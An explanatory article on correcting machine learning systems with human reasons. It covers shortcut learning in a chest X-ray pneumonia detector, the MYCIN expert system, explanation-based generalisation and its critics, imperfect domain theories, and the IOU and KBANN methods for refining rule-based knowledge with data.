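# Correcting neural models with human reasons: lessons from explanation-based learning and expert systems

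## What does it mean to correct a machine with reasons?

Correcting a machine with reasons means telling it whether an answer or action was right or wrong, and why. Artificial intelligence researchers worked on this from the 1970s to the 1990s, mostly with programs that stored human knowledge as written rules, and they kept detailed records of how much effort the work took. Interest declined when programs that learn from large collections of examples overtook hand-written rules. It has since returned, partly because those programs can reach right answers for reasons no human expert would accept, and marking an answer right or wrong does not address the reasons behind it.

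### A detector that could recognise the hospital

The best-known case comes from chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a program on X-rays from two American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York, but in only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A program that could tell which hospital an X-ray came from could therefore predict pneumonia fairly well without using any evidence from the lungs. To measure how well, the researchers ranked the X-rays by hospital alone, which gave an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia ranks above a randomly chosen one without it; guessing gives 0.5.) The trained program reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815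 on X-rays from Indiana, which were not used in training.

They then built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both, the program scored nearly the same on data from those hospitals (0.739) as on data from Indiana (0.732). When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, its score rose to 0.899 on data from those hospitals but fell to 0.641 on data from Indiana.

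Technicians place a metal token in the corner of the X-ray, and it can reveal which hospital took the image. Later accounts have changed the token into a watermark. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022), for example, describes a pneumonia detector that relied on watermarks naming the hospital. Zech and colleagues actually found the token by inspecting a separate network, which they had trained to identify the hospital, and the token was far from the only clue. When they divided each image into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough alone to identify an NIH X-ray with at least 95% certainty. A review, *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), points out that hospital information may be readable from a model's internals even if the model doesn't rely on it. The evidence that the pneumonia detector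 relied on the hospital comes instead from the experiment with lopsided training sets.

The review's term for the fault is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on an accessible cue that lacks the intended connection to the answer, and fails when the cue disappears. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) describe a real watermark case in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. An older type of image classifier recognised horses by a source tag in the corner of about a fifth of the horse photographs. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from car to horse. A neural network trained on the same photographs passed that test, but it recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding around the image.

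Newer medical models may still rely on shortcuts. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) reports signs that a model trained on X-rays and medical reports uses chest drains, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, as a cue for the condition. The evidence is only suggestive, because some of the drain annotations came from another program, and three of the five images that the researchers checked by eye showed a drain where the annotation had none.

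Suppose a detector reports pneumonia on an X-ray of clear lungs because of a hospital mark in the corner. Someone who notices the error can correct the detector with a label, a rule or a reason.

### Label, rule, reason

A label is the right answer attached to the example, here "no pneumonia". What a program can do with it depends on how the program learns. The detector of Zech and colleagues was a neural network, a program that passes its input through layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies numbers by other numbers, called weights, and adds up the results. This network had 6,963,081 adjustable numbers, nearly all of them weights, and nobody sets them by hand. Training begins with a loss, a single figure for how far the network's answers lie from the labels. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly.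 Each weight takes a small step the other way:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Zech and colleagues took a network already trained to classify everyday photographs and trained it further on X-rays, which is called fine-tuning.

A toy model shows what this procedure does with a hospital mark. Let the estimated probability of pneumonia be p = σ(c + a·lung + b·mark), where a, b and c are learned and σ maps any value to between 0 and 1. The input "lung" measures how diseased the lungs look, and "mark" is 1 on Mount Sinai X-rays and 0 on the rest. With the usual loss for yes-or-no questions, the gradient for b is the sum of p − y over the marked X-rays, where y is 1 for pneumonia and 0 for none. So b stops changing only when the average estimate on marked X-rays equals the share of them with pneumonia, 34.2%. It then accounts for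 whatever part of the difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals the lung input doesn't explain. Adding one marked X-ray labeled "no pneumonia" to tens of thousands hardly changes that share, so b barely changes.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, saw something like this in a full-sized network. They studied one attention head, a component that sets how much the network draws on each patch of an image. In 123 of 200 chest X-rays, the head weighted the top-left corner, where hospitals often print text, more than twice as heavily as the centre. After they fine-tuned the whole network on labelled X-rays, 121 of those 123 images still showed the pattern. They argue that the printed text helps to predict the diagnosis in the training data, so the gradient never discourages the network from using it. However, they trained on only 200 images,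 a very small set, and measured attention rather than diagnosis. When they disabled the head in an X-ray classifier, the classifier's predictions changed about as often on images without the pattern as on images with it.

A production rule is an IF-THEN statement that a program applies when its conditions match the current situation. Expert systems, which perform a specialist's task using knowledge written down explicitly, were usually built from such rules. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections, had about 200. *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program* (Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1975) includes this one: if the patient has a primary infection of the blood, the culture comes from a normally sterile site, and the bacteria probably entered through the gut, then there is suggestive evidence,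 of strength 0.7, that the organism is *Bacteroides*.

For the X-ray, the rule might be: IF the image carries a hospital mark, THEN ignore the area around it. Unlike the label, this rule covers every marked image as soon as someone enters it. But it assumes a program that can already check for a hospital mark. A neural network receives only pixels, so a programmer would have to write a separate mark-finder or blank out the corner. The rule also does nothing about other cues. Zech and colleagues trained another network that classified images as coming from Mount Sinai's emergency department or its inpatient wards without a single error. The two departments used different makes of scanner, and the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they went through images by hand, so they could not have written a rule against it beforehand.

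A reason might be that the mark shows where the patient had the X-ray, that the place does not cause pneumonia, and that the evidence is in the lungs. This covers the token, the inverted colours and the hospital habits that nobody has listed. But it includes no procedure, so somebody or something has to work out which pixels carry information about place before the reason can change an answer.

The reason is also not quite true. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, so where a scan was taken did give some information about how ill the patient was. The 2026 review warns that forcing a model to ignore such variables can remove a genuine shortcut, suppress a legitimate medical signal, or both. Human reasons tend to be broader and less exact than rules, and to leave their exceptions unstated.

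The distinction between rules and reasons also matters for the old expert systems, because most of their rules were not reasons. MYCIN's *Bacteroides* rule does not mention that these bacteria live in the gut, which is the fact that explains the rule. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) point out in *Expert Systems* that MYCIN had no model of how diseases cause symptoms or how treatments cure them. William Clancey argued in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that such rules compress an underlying model of disease, and that writing down the missing support makes a system easier to understand and modify.

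### Where the reason ends up

The most important difference between the old systems and the new ones is how they store a correction. A symbolic system, which works on explicit statements, stores each correction as a separate item. Davis and colleagues wanted each MYCIN rule to be "a single, modular chunk of knowledge" that made sense by itself. The program could both run a rule and translate it into English. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* recounts how Shortliffe added a debugging command that made MYCIN display the rule behind its current question. The team then saw that displaying the rule in English would partly justify the question to a doctor. Because the rule was displayed, anyone who disagreed with it knew which rule to change.

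A neural network has no such item. Fine-tuning spreads a correction over many weights, mixed in with everything else the network has learned. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, calls such knowledge "difficult if not impossible" for people to examine. "Impossible" looks too strong, since Muhumuza and Kalenzi traced the corner-reading to a particular head. But disabling that head together with two others had no effect specific to the affected images, so finding where the knowledge shows up was not enough to remove it.

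A person can also give a reason to a language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text, by putting it in the prompt, the text that the model receives when someone uses it. This leaves the weights unchanged, and people can read, edit or delete the reason, much as they can with a production rule. However, a rule interpreter can apply a rule only when its conditions hold, and it does so mechanically. A language model's response to a sentence in its prompt depends on its weights, so a person can't be sure what the model will do just from reading the sentence.

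### From expert systems to behaviour specifications

Expert systems grew out of research in the 1970s and became a large industry in the 1980s. Senator puts commercial investment in 1985 at around a billion dollars. In the same decade, researchers developed explanation-based learning, in which a program forms a general rule from one example by proving why the example fits the concept. By the end of the 1980s, enthusiasm for expert systems had collapsed. In Senator's account, people had learned that the systems were brittle, could not learn, and were expensive to build and maintain.

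Statistical learning took their place, in the hope that programs could learn from data and people would not have to write the knowledge down. A 2012 breakthrough in computer vision and the 2017 introduction of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, made learning from examples the dominant method. Human reasons then came back into use in two forms. One is explanation supervision, which trains a neural network on both labels and human statements of which features matter. The other is the behaviour specification, a document stating how a language model should act and why, which developers use in training or evaluation.

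### What correction costs

Scalability is how the effort of correction grows with the amount of knowledge. If a person must supply a reason for each example, effort grows in proportion to the number of examples. Zech and colleagues had 158,323 X-rays from three hospital systems, and outlining the relevant part of each would take over 2,600 hours at a minute apiece. Written rules avoid this because one rule covers many cases, but rules can affect one another. A set of n rules contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 19,900 for 200 rules and 1,999,000 for 2,000. Modular rules should make it unnecessary to check most of those pairs, and whether they did so in practice is documented.

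Brittleness is failure just outside the cases that the builders foresaw. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, named brittleness and the amount of labour required as the two major limits on building large software. They had expert systems in mind, but the pneumonia detector's fall from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana fits the description well. An expert system given a case outside its rules may give no sign that anything has changed, and the same is true of a network in a new hospital.

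Upkeep is the continuing work of changing, testing and repairing stored knowledge after a system is in use. For example, if a hospital buys a new scanner, a rule about the old one's markings becomes useless or harmful. Upkeep also includes catching regressions, which are cases that the system handled correctly before a change but gets wrong afterward. Budgets tended to omit this work. Bobrow and colleagues describe projects that ended abruptly when their sponsors realized too late how much further development and maintenance would cost. They also report that maintenance stayed expensive even for XCON, the much-praised expert system that the Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure its computers, although XCON's builders had expected production rules to make the knowledge easier to manage.

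## How does explanation-based learning generalise from one example?

The pneumonia detector trained on tens of thousands of labelled X-rays and still learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. Explanation-based learning (EBL) instead uses a single example and a body of written knowledge about the subject. The program uses that knowledge to prove that the example fits the concept, then builds a general rule from the details the proof needed and drops the rest.

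People sometimes learn this way too. Ellman (1989), in *Explanation-Based Learning*, describes a student watching a teacher play Hearts, a card game in which every heart a player wins costs a point. Someone has led the eight of hearts. The teacher holds the queen, seven, four and two of hearts, and plays the seven. A student who understands the game can work out why. The trick contains hearts, so it is better to lose it. High cards are dangerous later, so it is better to get rid of them now, and the seven is the highest heart that is sure to lose. This reasoning doesn't depend on the score or the teacher's clubs, so the student can ignore them and keep a general rule: when a trick contains hearts, play the highest legal card that is certain to lose it. In another game, where someone has led spades, the student can use the same rule to choose the eight of spades, a card that was not part of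 the example.

### Four inputs and two steps

STRIPS, a robot planner from 1972, generalised its plans by analysing why they worked. In the early 1980s, Mitchell, DeJong and Silver each independently developed a larger system of this kind. *Explanation-Based Generalization* (Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, 1986) then proposed a single procedure, EBG, that was meant to cover them all.

Explanation-based generalisation (EBG) takes four inputs. The goal concept defines what the program should learn to recognise, in terms too abstract to check directly. The training example is one positive case, described by its basic features. The domain theory is the set of rules and facts the program uses to build its explanation. The operationality criterion specifies which terms the finished rule may contain, in practice those the program can check with little computation.

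The procedure has two steps, "explain" and "generalise". To explain, the program uses the domain theory to prove that the example satisfies the goal concept, continuing each branch of the proof until it reaches a permitted term. To generalise, it works backwards through the proof from the goal to find the general conditions under which the same proof would hold, and these conditions become the learned rule.

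### A box on an end table

Mitchell and colleagues work through a small example about stacking objects. The goal concept is that x is safe to stack on y if y is not fragile or x is lighter than y. The training example is a red box, of volume 1 and density 0.1, sitting on a blue end table. The description also records who owns each object. The domain theory contains these rules and facts:

- An object's weight is its volume times its density.
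- If one object weighs less than another, it is lighter.
- An end table weighs 5, as a default.
- 0.1 is less than 5.

The operationality criterion permits the features that describe examples, such as volume, density and colour, plus a few easy comparisons such as "less than". "Lighter" is not among these, so the program can't end its explanation there.

The proof starts with the box, which has volume 1 and density 0.1, so it weighs 0.1. The object underneath is an end table, so it weighs 5. Since 0.1 is less than 5, the box is lighter than the table and is therefore safe to stack on it. The proof doesn't use fragility, because the goal concept contains an "or" and only one of the two conditions has to be proved.

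This proof used the volume and density of the upper object and the fact that the lower one is an end table. It didn't use the colour or owner of either object, or the fact that the upper one is a box, so the generalisation leaves those details out. A program that learns by comparing examples would have needed examples of boxes in several colours before it could rule colour out.

What is left still describes only objects of volume 1 and density 0.1. To generalise beyond these values, the program replaces the two objects with variables and works backwards from the goal through each rule, finding what must be true for that rule to produce its conclusion. This is called regression.

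| Rule in the proof | What must hold for x to be safe on y |
|---|---|
| If x is lighter than y, then x is safe to stack on y | x is lighter than y |
| If x weighs w₁, y weighs w₂ and w₁ < w₂, then x is lighter than y | x weighs w₁, y weighs w₂, and w₁ < w₂ |
| Weight is volume times density | x has volume v and density d, y weighs w₂, and v·d < w₂ |
| An end table weighs 5 | x has volume v and density d, y is an end table, and v·d < 5 |

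The last row contains only permitted terms, so the program stops and stores the result:

IF y is an end table and the volume of x times its density is less than 5, THEN x is safe to stack on y.

The 1 and the 0.1 have become variables, but the 5 has stayed because the theory gives every end table that weight. Simply replacing every constant with a variable would not have worked. Mooney and Bennett (1986), in *A Domain Independent Explanation-Based Generalizer*, repeat a warning from the STRIPS work. A robot goes from room 1 to room 2 and pushes a box back into room 1. If a program just replaces the names with variables, the plan works only when the box ends up in the room where the robot started, though neither going through doors nor pushing boxes requires that. Tracing the conditions through the actions allows the final room to differ from the starting room.

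An object of volume 20 and density 0.2 weighs 4, so the stacking rule classifies it as safe to stack on an end table. At volume 30 it weighs 6 and the rule doesn't apply, but it may still be safe to stack, since the table may be sturdy. The learned conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary. The rule also doesn't cover desks and bookcases, because the theory had a default weight only for end tables. If the theory had included a default weight for furniture in general, the same red box would have produced a rule about furniture in general. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that how far the program generalises depends largely on how generally someone phrased the theory.

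Still, the proof led directly to a rule that depends on a product of two features. A program searching many examples for common features would reach that product only after trying a vast number of simpler candidates. One irrelevant candidate that Mitchell and colleagues suggest is whether the owners of the two objects are of different sexes. By the same logic, an EBL program with a theory that derived pneumonia from the state of the lungs would leave the hospital mark on an X-ray out of its rule, just as it leaves out the owner of the box, even if nobody knew the mark was there.

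### Why the rule has to be cheap to check

Operationality requires the learned definition to be in a form that the program can use. The program starts with a correct definition, "y is not fragile or x is lighter than y". If any correct definition were acceptable, the program could return this one unchanged and, in the words of Mitchell and colleagues, "there would be nothing to learn".

In Mitchell and colleagues' cup example, the goal concept defines a cup by function, as a liftable, stable, open vessel. A vision system cannot detect liftability, but after explaining one cup, the program has a definition based on a flat bottom, a handle, light weight and a hollow that points upwards. They also mention in a footnote that a learned rule could slow a problem solver down if its terms take a lot of computation to evaluate, which later turned out to be a serious difficulty.

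If learning only means restating a definition in terms that are easier to check, a program can in principle do it without an example. It could use the theory to restate the goal concept in every possible way, but for cups this would amount to designing every possible cup, including those nobody will ever make. The example directs the effort towards the kinds of cup that actually turn up.

### Did the rule stay too close to its example?

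DeJong and Mooney (1986) replied in *Explanation-Based Learning* that EBG kept too much of the example, though they shared its general approach. They had been building programs that learned from stories and from watching others solve problems.

In one of their kidnapping stories, John points a gun at Mary, who is wearing blue jeans, drives her to his hotel and locks her in his room. He then telephones her father Fred, a millionaire, and exchanges her for $250,000. EBG would correctly discard the jeans, but it would keep the telephone because the proof depends on it. Fred pays only because he learns from the call that Mary is a captive. The program would therefore learn a concept of kidnapping that requires a telephone and a victim who is the payer's daughter.

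The stacking rule has a milder version of this fault. Suppose the theory also gives ashtrays a default weight of 1, and someone wants to put an ashtray of unknown density on the end table. The ashtray is obviously light enough, but the learned rule can't be applied because it calculates weight from volume and density. This does no harm, since the original theory can still answer the question, but the learned rule ought to cover this case.

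Learning by watching adds another problem because the expert may be clumsy. DeJong and Mooney describe a robot arm that learns to assemble a miniature bench from a demonstration with three slow straight-line moves and a rotation. One faster movement could replace the rotation and two of the straight-line moves. The program's theory must already cover what these movements do, since the program could explain the demonstration. But EBG would keep the slow sequence because it never alters the structure of the proof.

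They also objected to defining operationality as a fixed list of permitted terms, because how hard a term is to check depends on the whole statement. "Provable" is easy to check for 2 + 2 = 4 but was hard to check for Fermat's last theorem, which nobody had proved in 1986. Even "volume" is easy to check for a box and hard for an irregular lump. *Reasoning About Operationality for Explanation-Based Learning* describes a later system, ROE, which proves that the terms in a rule are easy to check for the training example, generalises that proof as well, and stores the resulting conditions with the rule.

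Regression can also leave a rule's conclusion too general. This happens in some proofs where two variables in the goal stand for the same person. In DeJong and Mooney's example, the program explains a suicide using a general rule about one person killing another. Regression finds the right conditions on the person who dies but leaves the conclusion as "x kills y", where x can be anyone. Running the proof forwards again from the general conditions corrects the conclusion to "y kills y".

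DeJong and Mooney's method organises knowledge into schemata, which are general plans such as CAPTURE or BARGAIN, each with its preconditions and effects. While the program builds its explanation, it keeps two lists of what each variable stands for. The SPECIFIC list holds the details of the example story, such as John and Mary. The GENERAL list holds only the matches needed to fit the rules together. Applying the GENERAL list to the finished explanation generalises all of it, including the conclusion, without a second pass.

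The more important change is pruning. If the program already has a schema for part of the story, it removes the details beneath that schema, because it can fill them in some other way next time. It removes the gun, the car and the hotel room from under CAPTURE, and the telephone call from under COMMUNICATE. If the program has been watching someone else, it also swaps in any more efficient method it already has. The kidnapping then becomes one person capturing another, telling a third who has money and cares about the captive, and trading the captive for the money. Any goal for which the program has a schema counts as operational, so operationality is no longer an input, and the range of such goals grows as the program learns.

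Mooney and Bennett compared this method's core generalising step, which they named EGGS, with the STRIPS method and a repaired EBG. They concluded that all three arrive at the same general explanation, though EGGS uses fewer operations. The disagreement was therefore over pruning, which makes a definition more general but harder to apply. Mitchell and colleagues had noticed this trade-off with cups. A definition that specifies only "graspable" covers both mugs with handles and conical cups without them, but the program then has to work out whether each new object is graspable.

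### Faster, or better informed?

Dietterich (1986), in *Learning at the Knowledge Level*, raised a more basic doubt about whether programs like these learn anything. He used an idea from Allen Newell, who proposed describing a system only by its goals and knowledge, ignoring how it stores the knowledge or how long it takes to use it. Under this description, a system that knows some facts also knows everything that follows from them.

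LEX2, a program from Mitchell's group, learned which operation to try when solving an integral. Before training, it could already solve every integral within reach of its operations by trying them all, given enough time. Training made it faster, which Dietterich calls symbol-level learning. Knowledge-level learning requires that a system can afterwards settle at least one question it couldn't have settled before, however long it ran. It must also still be able to settle all the earlier questions, though its answers may change, so correcting a mistaken belief is allowed. A system that only makes deductions can't learn at the knowledge level without outside information, because it can only work out the consequences of what it started with.

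The stacking rule fits this description exactly. If the rule classifies an object as safe to stack on an end table, the same conclusion would have followed from the original theory in slightly more steps.

Mitchell and colleagues anticipated the objection and accepted it as true, but thought it "somewhat misleading". They gave the example of chess, where the rules imply the best possible strategy. Anyone who has heard the rules therefore knows, in principle, everything about the game, yet a beginner clearly still has more to learn. Dietterich also found it "very unsatisfying" that knowing the rules should count as knowing everything, and avoided this consequence by treating the chess master as two parts. One part has the rules and could in theory search every continuation. The other is a store of recognised positions, which gains knowledge as it grows.

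This separates two claims that are easy to confuse, though it seems partly a matter of definition, since nothing about the chess master depends on where an observer draws the line. The chess example shows that working out the consequences of a theory can be enormously valuable, but not that doing so can supply a fact the theory lacks. A person correcting a machine is very often trying to supply such a fact.

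Other researchers argued that the same method could acquire new knowledge if people used it differently. Flann and Dietterich (1989), in *A Study of Explanation-Based Methods for Inductive Learning*, use Michael Pazzani's program OCCAM as an example. OCCAM processed an account of one country threatening to stop selling an essential product to another. It could explain the threat as coercion using its existing theory. It then treated the conditions that made this coercion work as the definition of a narrower concept, the economic sanction. The theory did not imply this definition, so OCCAM had gone beyond the knowledge it started with.

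LEX2 generalised by guessing, however, and such guesses can be wrong. After solving the integral of 5x², it concluded that the best first move for any constant times a power of x (other than x⁻¹) was to take the constant outside the integral. For 0·x⁴, it is better to simplify the expression to zero. Flann and Dietterich take this as evidence that LEX2 had been guessing all along, although Dietterich had earlier classified it as pure speed-up learning. They also report that such guesses depend on how the theory is written. For example, Pazzani had to add features to OCCAM's descriptions of events before its definition of a sanction included the fact that the threatened country would pay more for the product elsewhere.

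Rosenbloom and Aasman (1990), in *Knowledge Level and Inductive Uses of Chunking (EBL)*, instead allowed the theory to contain statements that the program does not yet accept as true. Suppose a program classifies dolphins as fish, and someone tells it that Fred, a dolphin, is warm-blooded. It can explain this if dolphins are mammals and mammals are warm-blooded. The example therefore supports the statement that dolphins are mammals, and the program revises its classification.

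This is the best of the replies, because it describes an actual correction. But "dolphins are mammals" had to be available to the program beforehand, at least as a possibility. Rosenbloom and Aasman consider the extreme case of a theory that can generate every possible statement and believes none of them. With such a theory, the right examples could teach the program anything, but nearly all of what it learns then seems to come from the examples and very little from the explanation.

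### What a person's reason can change

Dietterich's simplest example is also the closest to a person giving a program a reason. MRS, a database that can draw conclusions, contains the rule that all men are mortal but can't answer whether Homer is mortal. When someone enters the fact that Homer is a man, it answers yes. By Dietterich's definition this is real learning, because the new fact came from outside. But MRS could use that fact to answer the question only because it already had the rule.

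The same thing would happen in the stacking program. Suppose a crate weighs 8, and someone tells the program that the crate is safe on an end table because the table is made of oak. A person would understand this immediately. The program can't show that the crate is lighter than the table, because the crate weighs 8 and the table 5. Its definition would also be satisfied if the table weren't fragile, but no rule above lets it conclude anything about fragility. So the program can record that the table is oak, but it can't use that fact to explain why the crate is safe there.

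For the system to use the person's reason, somebody has to add that oak furniture is not fragile. This claim is broader than the person's and has exceptions. Once it is added, a single example is enough to produce a rule that covers all oak furniture. Because the goal concept requires only "not fragile *or* lighter", this rule will classify placing a grand piano on an oak coffee table as safe.

The written theory has one clear advantage over a network's weights. Ellman points out that it consists of direct statements about the subject, so an expert can judge them before the program has seen any examples. If someone gives a reason and it has no effect, they can look through the rules to find the missing connection. DeJong and Mooney hoped that programs could learn by watching experts work, so that no one would have to put the knowledge into words. But a program can learn from an expert's action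 only if it can explain the action, which requires the same connecting rules. Mitchell and colleagues thought it unrealistic, for most real-world tasks, to assume that a program would start with such a strong theory.

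## What happened when the explanation was wrong or incomplete?

Explanation-based learning can generalise from a single example only because it treats its domain theory as correct. *A Survey of Machine Learning Systems Integrating Explanation-Based and Similarity-Based Methods* (Danyluk, 1989) describes ten attempts to make up for a weak theory by comparing many examples.

### Incomplete, inconsistent, intractable

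Mitchell and colleagues had already divided faulty theories into three kinds. One is the incomplete theory, which lacks something the proof needs. For example, no theory of economics can prove why a particular share doubled in price over a year. An incomplete theory may still help, since even a weak one suggests that the company's cash matters and its president's middle initial doesn't.

An inconsistent theory leads to contradictory conclusions. An intractable theory contains everything needed for a proof, but the proof takes too much computation. In chess, for example, nobody could work through a proof that a given opening move is sound. People use approximations instead, such as assuming that a king surrounded by friendly pieces is safe.

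Rajamoney and DeJong (1987), in *The Classification, Detection and Handling of Imperfect Theory Problems*, objected that these faults overlap. An approximation that makes a theory tractable may also make it inconsistent. A theory may yield contradictory conclusions only because it lacks a fact that would have ruled one of them out. They suggested starting from symptoms that a program can detect: a gap in a proof, proofs of contradictory conclusions, several rival proofs when only one can be right, or running out of time or memory.

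In Rajamoney and DeJong's example, someone heats a mixture of alcohol and water, and an unknown liquid collects in a second container. The program's theory doesn't specify which boils first, so the program constructs three explanations, in which the liquid is alcohol, water or a mixture. The researchers wanted the program to choose among these by designing an experiment, in this case a test of the liquid.

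*Using and Refining Simplifications* (Chien, 1989) took a similar approach to intractable theories. The program learns a plan from a limited amount of reasoning, then monitors the plan's execution. If the result is unexpected, the program explains it and uses the explanation to refine the plan. This avoids an exhaustive proof, but it's suitable only where people can tolerate the failures.

### An end table that weighs 3

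Mitchell and colleagues themselves pointed out that the stacking theory from the last section is inconsistent. For an end table with a volume of 30 and a density of 0.1, the theory's default gives a weight of 5, but multiplying volume by density gives 3.

Suppose this table is fragile and can safely hold only lighter boxes. A box of volume 20 and density 0.2 weighs 4, which is too heavy for this table. But the learned rule accepts anything lighter than 5 on an end table, so the program classifies the box as safe.

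None of Rajamoney and DeJong's symptoms would have appeared when the program learned this rule. The proof was short and had no gaps. The description of the original end table didn't include its volume or density, so the program had no second weight to compare with the default.

Learning also made the fault harder to find. With the original theory, a program could work out both weights for the new table and detect the contradiction. The learned rule contains only the number 5, and a program that applies it directly doesn't use the table's volume or density. Mitchell and colleagues considered the justification that came with each generalisation to be the main advantage of their method. Here the justification is a valid proof from a false premise, and nothing in the rule marks it as doubtful.

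The obvious repair is to change the theory so that the default applies only when the table's real weight is unknown. That would correct later proofs, but the old rule would remain until somebody removed it or made the program relearn it.

### Explaining only part of the concept

Sometimes a theory is correct but incomplete. Mooney (1993) developed a method for this case, called IOU, in *Induction Over the Unexplained*. IOU uses the theory for the part of a concept that the theory can explain, and data for the rest.

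Mooney's example is a theory of drinking vessels. It can prove that an object is stable, liftable and open at the top, but it can't distinguish cups from mugs or shot glasses. Someone supplies five labelled objects, all of them cylindrical:

| Object | Is it a cup? | Does it satisfy the theory? | Colour | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup 1 | yes | yes | white | small |
| Cup 2 | yes | yes | red | small |
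| Shot glass | no | yes | white | tiny |
| Mug | no | yes | copper | large |
| Can | no | no | silver | small |

IOU first lists the features that the theory mentions, such as the handle and the flat bottom. It then discards the can because the theory already excludes it. The can has no handle or insulation, so nobody could hold it with a hot drink inside. Next, IOU removes the listed features from the remaining four descriptions, leaving only colour, volume and shape. It passes these to ID3, a standard program that builds a decision tree from labelled examples. ID3 finds that small volume separates the cups from the others. IOU combines this result with the theory to define a cup as a drinking vessel with a small volume.

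When ID3 received all five full descriptions but no theory, it produced the rule that a cup is anything red, or anything white with a handle. The rule fits every example but is obviously wrong.

The division between explained and unexplained features came partly from an experiment by Ahn and Brewer on how people learn about the potlatch, a ceremony of Native American peoples of the Northwest. People with some background knowledge needed only one description to learn the parts that served the host's social standing, but several to learn the purely ritual parts.

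In a larger test with artificial cups, IOU began 25 percentage points ahead of ID3, because the theory already excluded a quarter of the objects. After 30 examples the lead was down to 5 points. The smaller gap understates the difference between what the two programs had learned. In one run that Mooney picked at random, IOU had found exactly the right definition. ID3, like the pneumonia detector, scored well without learning the right concept. Its definition was 92% accurate but left out weight, handles and insulation.

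Mooney also wanted to test IOU on real data but could not find a suitable theory written by an expert. Instead, he ran ID3 on a whole data set, turned the result into rules, and deleted 20% of the features from the rules for each category. On 289 cases of soybean disease, the damaged rules were 50% accurate. With these rules and 100 examples, IOU did about as well as a purely data-driven learner did with 200 examples.

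But the damaged rules had come partly from the test cases, which gave IOU an advantage. Mooney therefore repeated the experiment with test cases that had not been used to make the rules. IOU still learned faster at first, but by 95 examples it was no longer significantly better on the soybean data. Some of the new rules wrongly excluded genuine cases, and IOU can only add conditions to a theory, not relax them. The experiments are good evidence that a learner needs fewer examples when it starts with a partial theory. They are weaker evidence about theories written by people, since a program had produced the ones tested.

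IOU would also be the wrong tool for the end table. If someone rewrote the stacking theory in the simpler form that IOU accepts and labelled the box of weight 4 as unsafe, IOU would remove volume and density before looking for a pattern, because the theory mentions both. It would then have to account for the accident from the remaining features, such as the table's colour or its owner's name.

### Turning rules into a network

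*Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) describes KBANN, a system designed to correct theories with any mixture of faults. KBANN translates written rules into a neural network and then trains it on labelled examples.

KBANN turns each conclusion in the rules into a unit of the network, and each condition into a weighted connection to that unit. The unit adds up its weighted inputs, subtracts a threshold called the bias, and converts the result to a value between 0 and 1 using the function σ from the toy pneumonia model. KBANN gives each condition a weight of 4, or −4 if the rule requires the condition to be false. If a rule has P positive conditions, the bias is 4 × (P − ½).

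For example, under one rule, a stretch of DNA is a promoter if it has the right "contact" and the right "conformation". The rule has two conditions, so its unit has a bias of 6. When both hold, the unit receives 8 − 6 = 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88, which counts as yes. When only one holds, it receives 4 − 6 = −2, and σ(−2) is about 0.12, which counts as no. If several rules lead to the same conclusion, each gets its own unit, and these feed a further unit with a bias of only 2, so any one of them is enough. Without the separate units, half of one rule and half of another might add up to a yes.

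At this point the network gives the same answers as the rules. To let it learn what the rules left out, KBANN adds inputs that an expert considers relevant but the rules don't mention, and connects neighbouring layers with links of almost zero weight. It also adds spare units if the user wishes. Finally, it changes every weight by a tiny random amount so that identical units can develop differently.

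Training adjusts all these weights by following the gradient, but a network built from rules starts out confident, giving answers close to 0 or 1 even where the rules are wrong. With the error measure that was standard at the time, the gradient almost vanishes for such answers, so the worst mistakes are the hardest to correct. Towell and Shavlik switched to cross-entropy, whose gradient depends on the plain difference between the answer and the label, so a confident mistake produces a large correction.

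Training can loosen a rule that is too strict. For example, a rule that requires six particular letters of DNA has a bias of 22, and each correct letter adds 4. Five correct letters give 20 − 22 = −2, which counts as no. If training lowers the bias to 18, five correct letters give +2, and the rule now means "any five of these six". This would take six separate rules in ordinary IF-THEN form.

### Finding where genes begin

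A promoter is a short stretch of DNA just before a gene, where an enzyme attaches to begin copying the gene. Towell and Shavlik had 53 examples of promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 letters long. A colleague, M. Noordewier, had derived the rules from the biological literature. They require particular letters at two sites, about 35 and 10 letters before the point where copying begins, along with certain patterns elsewhere.

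Used alone, the rules classified all 106 sequences as non-promoters. Since 53 of them were promoters, the rules did no better than guessing. Mooney, in *Automated Knowledge-Base Refinement*, suggests that strict rules do badly here because the enzyme can form bonds with the DNA at several places and needs enough of these bonds, but not all of them.

To compare learning speeds, Towell and Shavlik held back 26 sequences for testing and trained on up to 80 of the others. They repeated this with eleven orderings of the data and ten sets of starting weights. After 80 examples, KBANN misclassified about two of the 26 test sequences, an error rate of about 7.5%. An ordinary network misclassified roughly three, an error rate about four percentage points higher. The rules alone would misclassify 13 on average.

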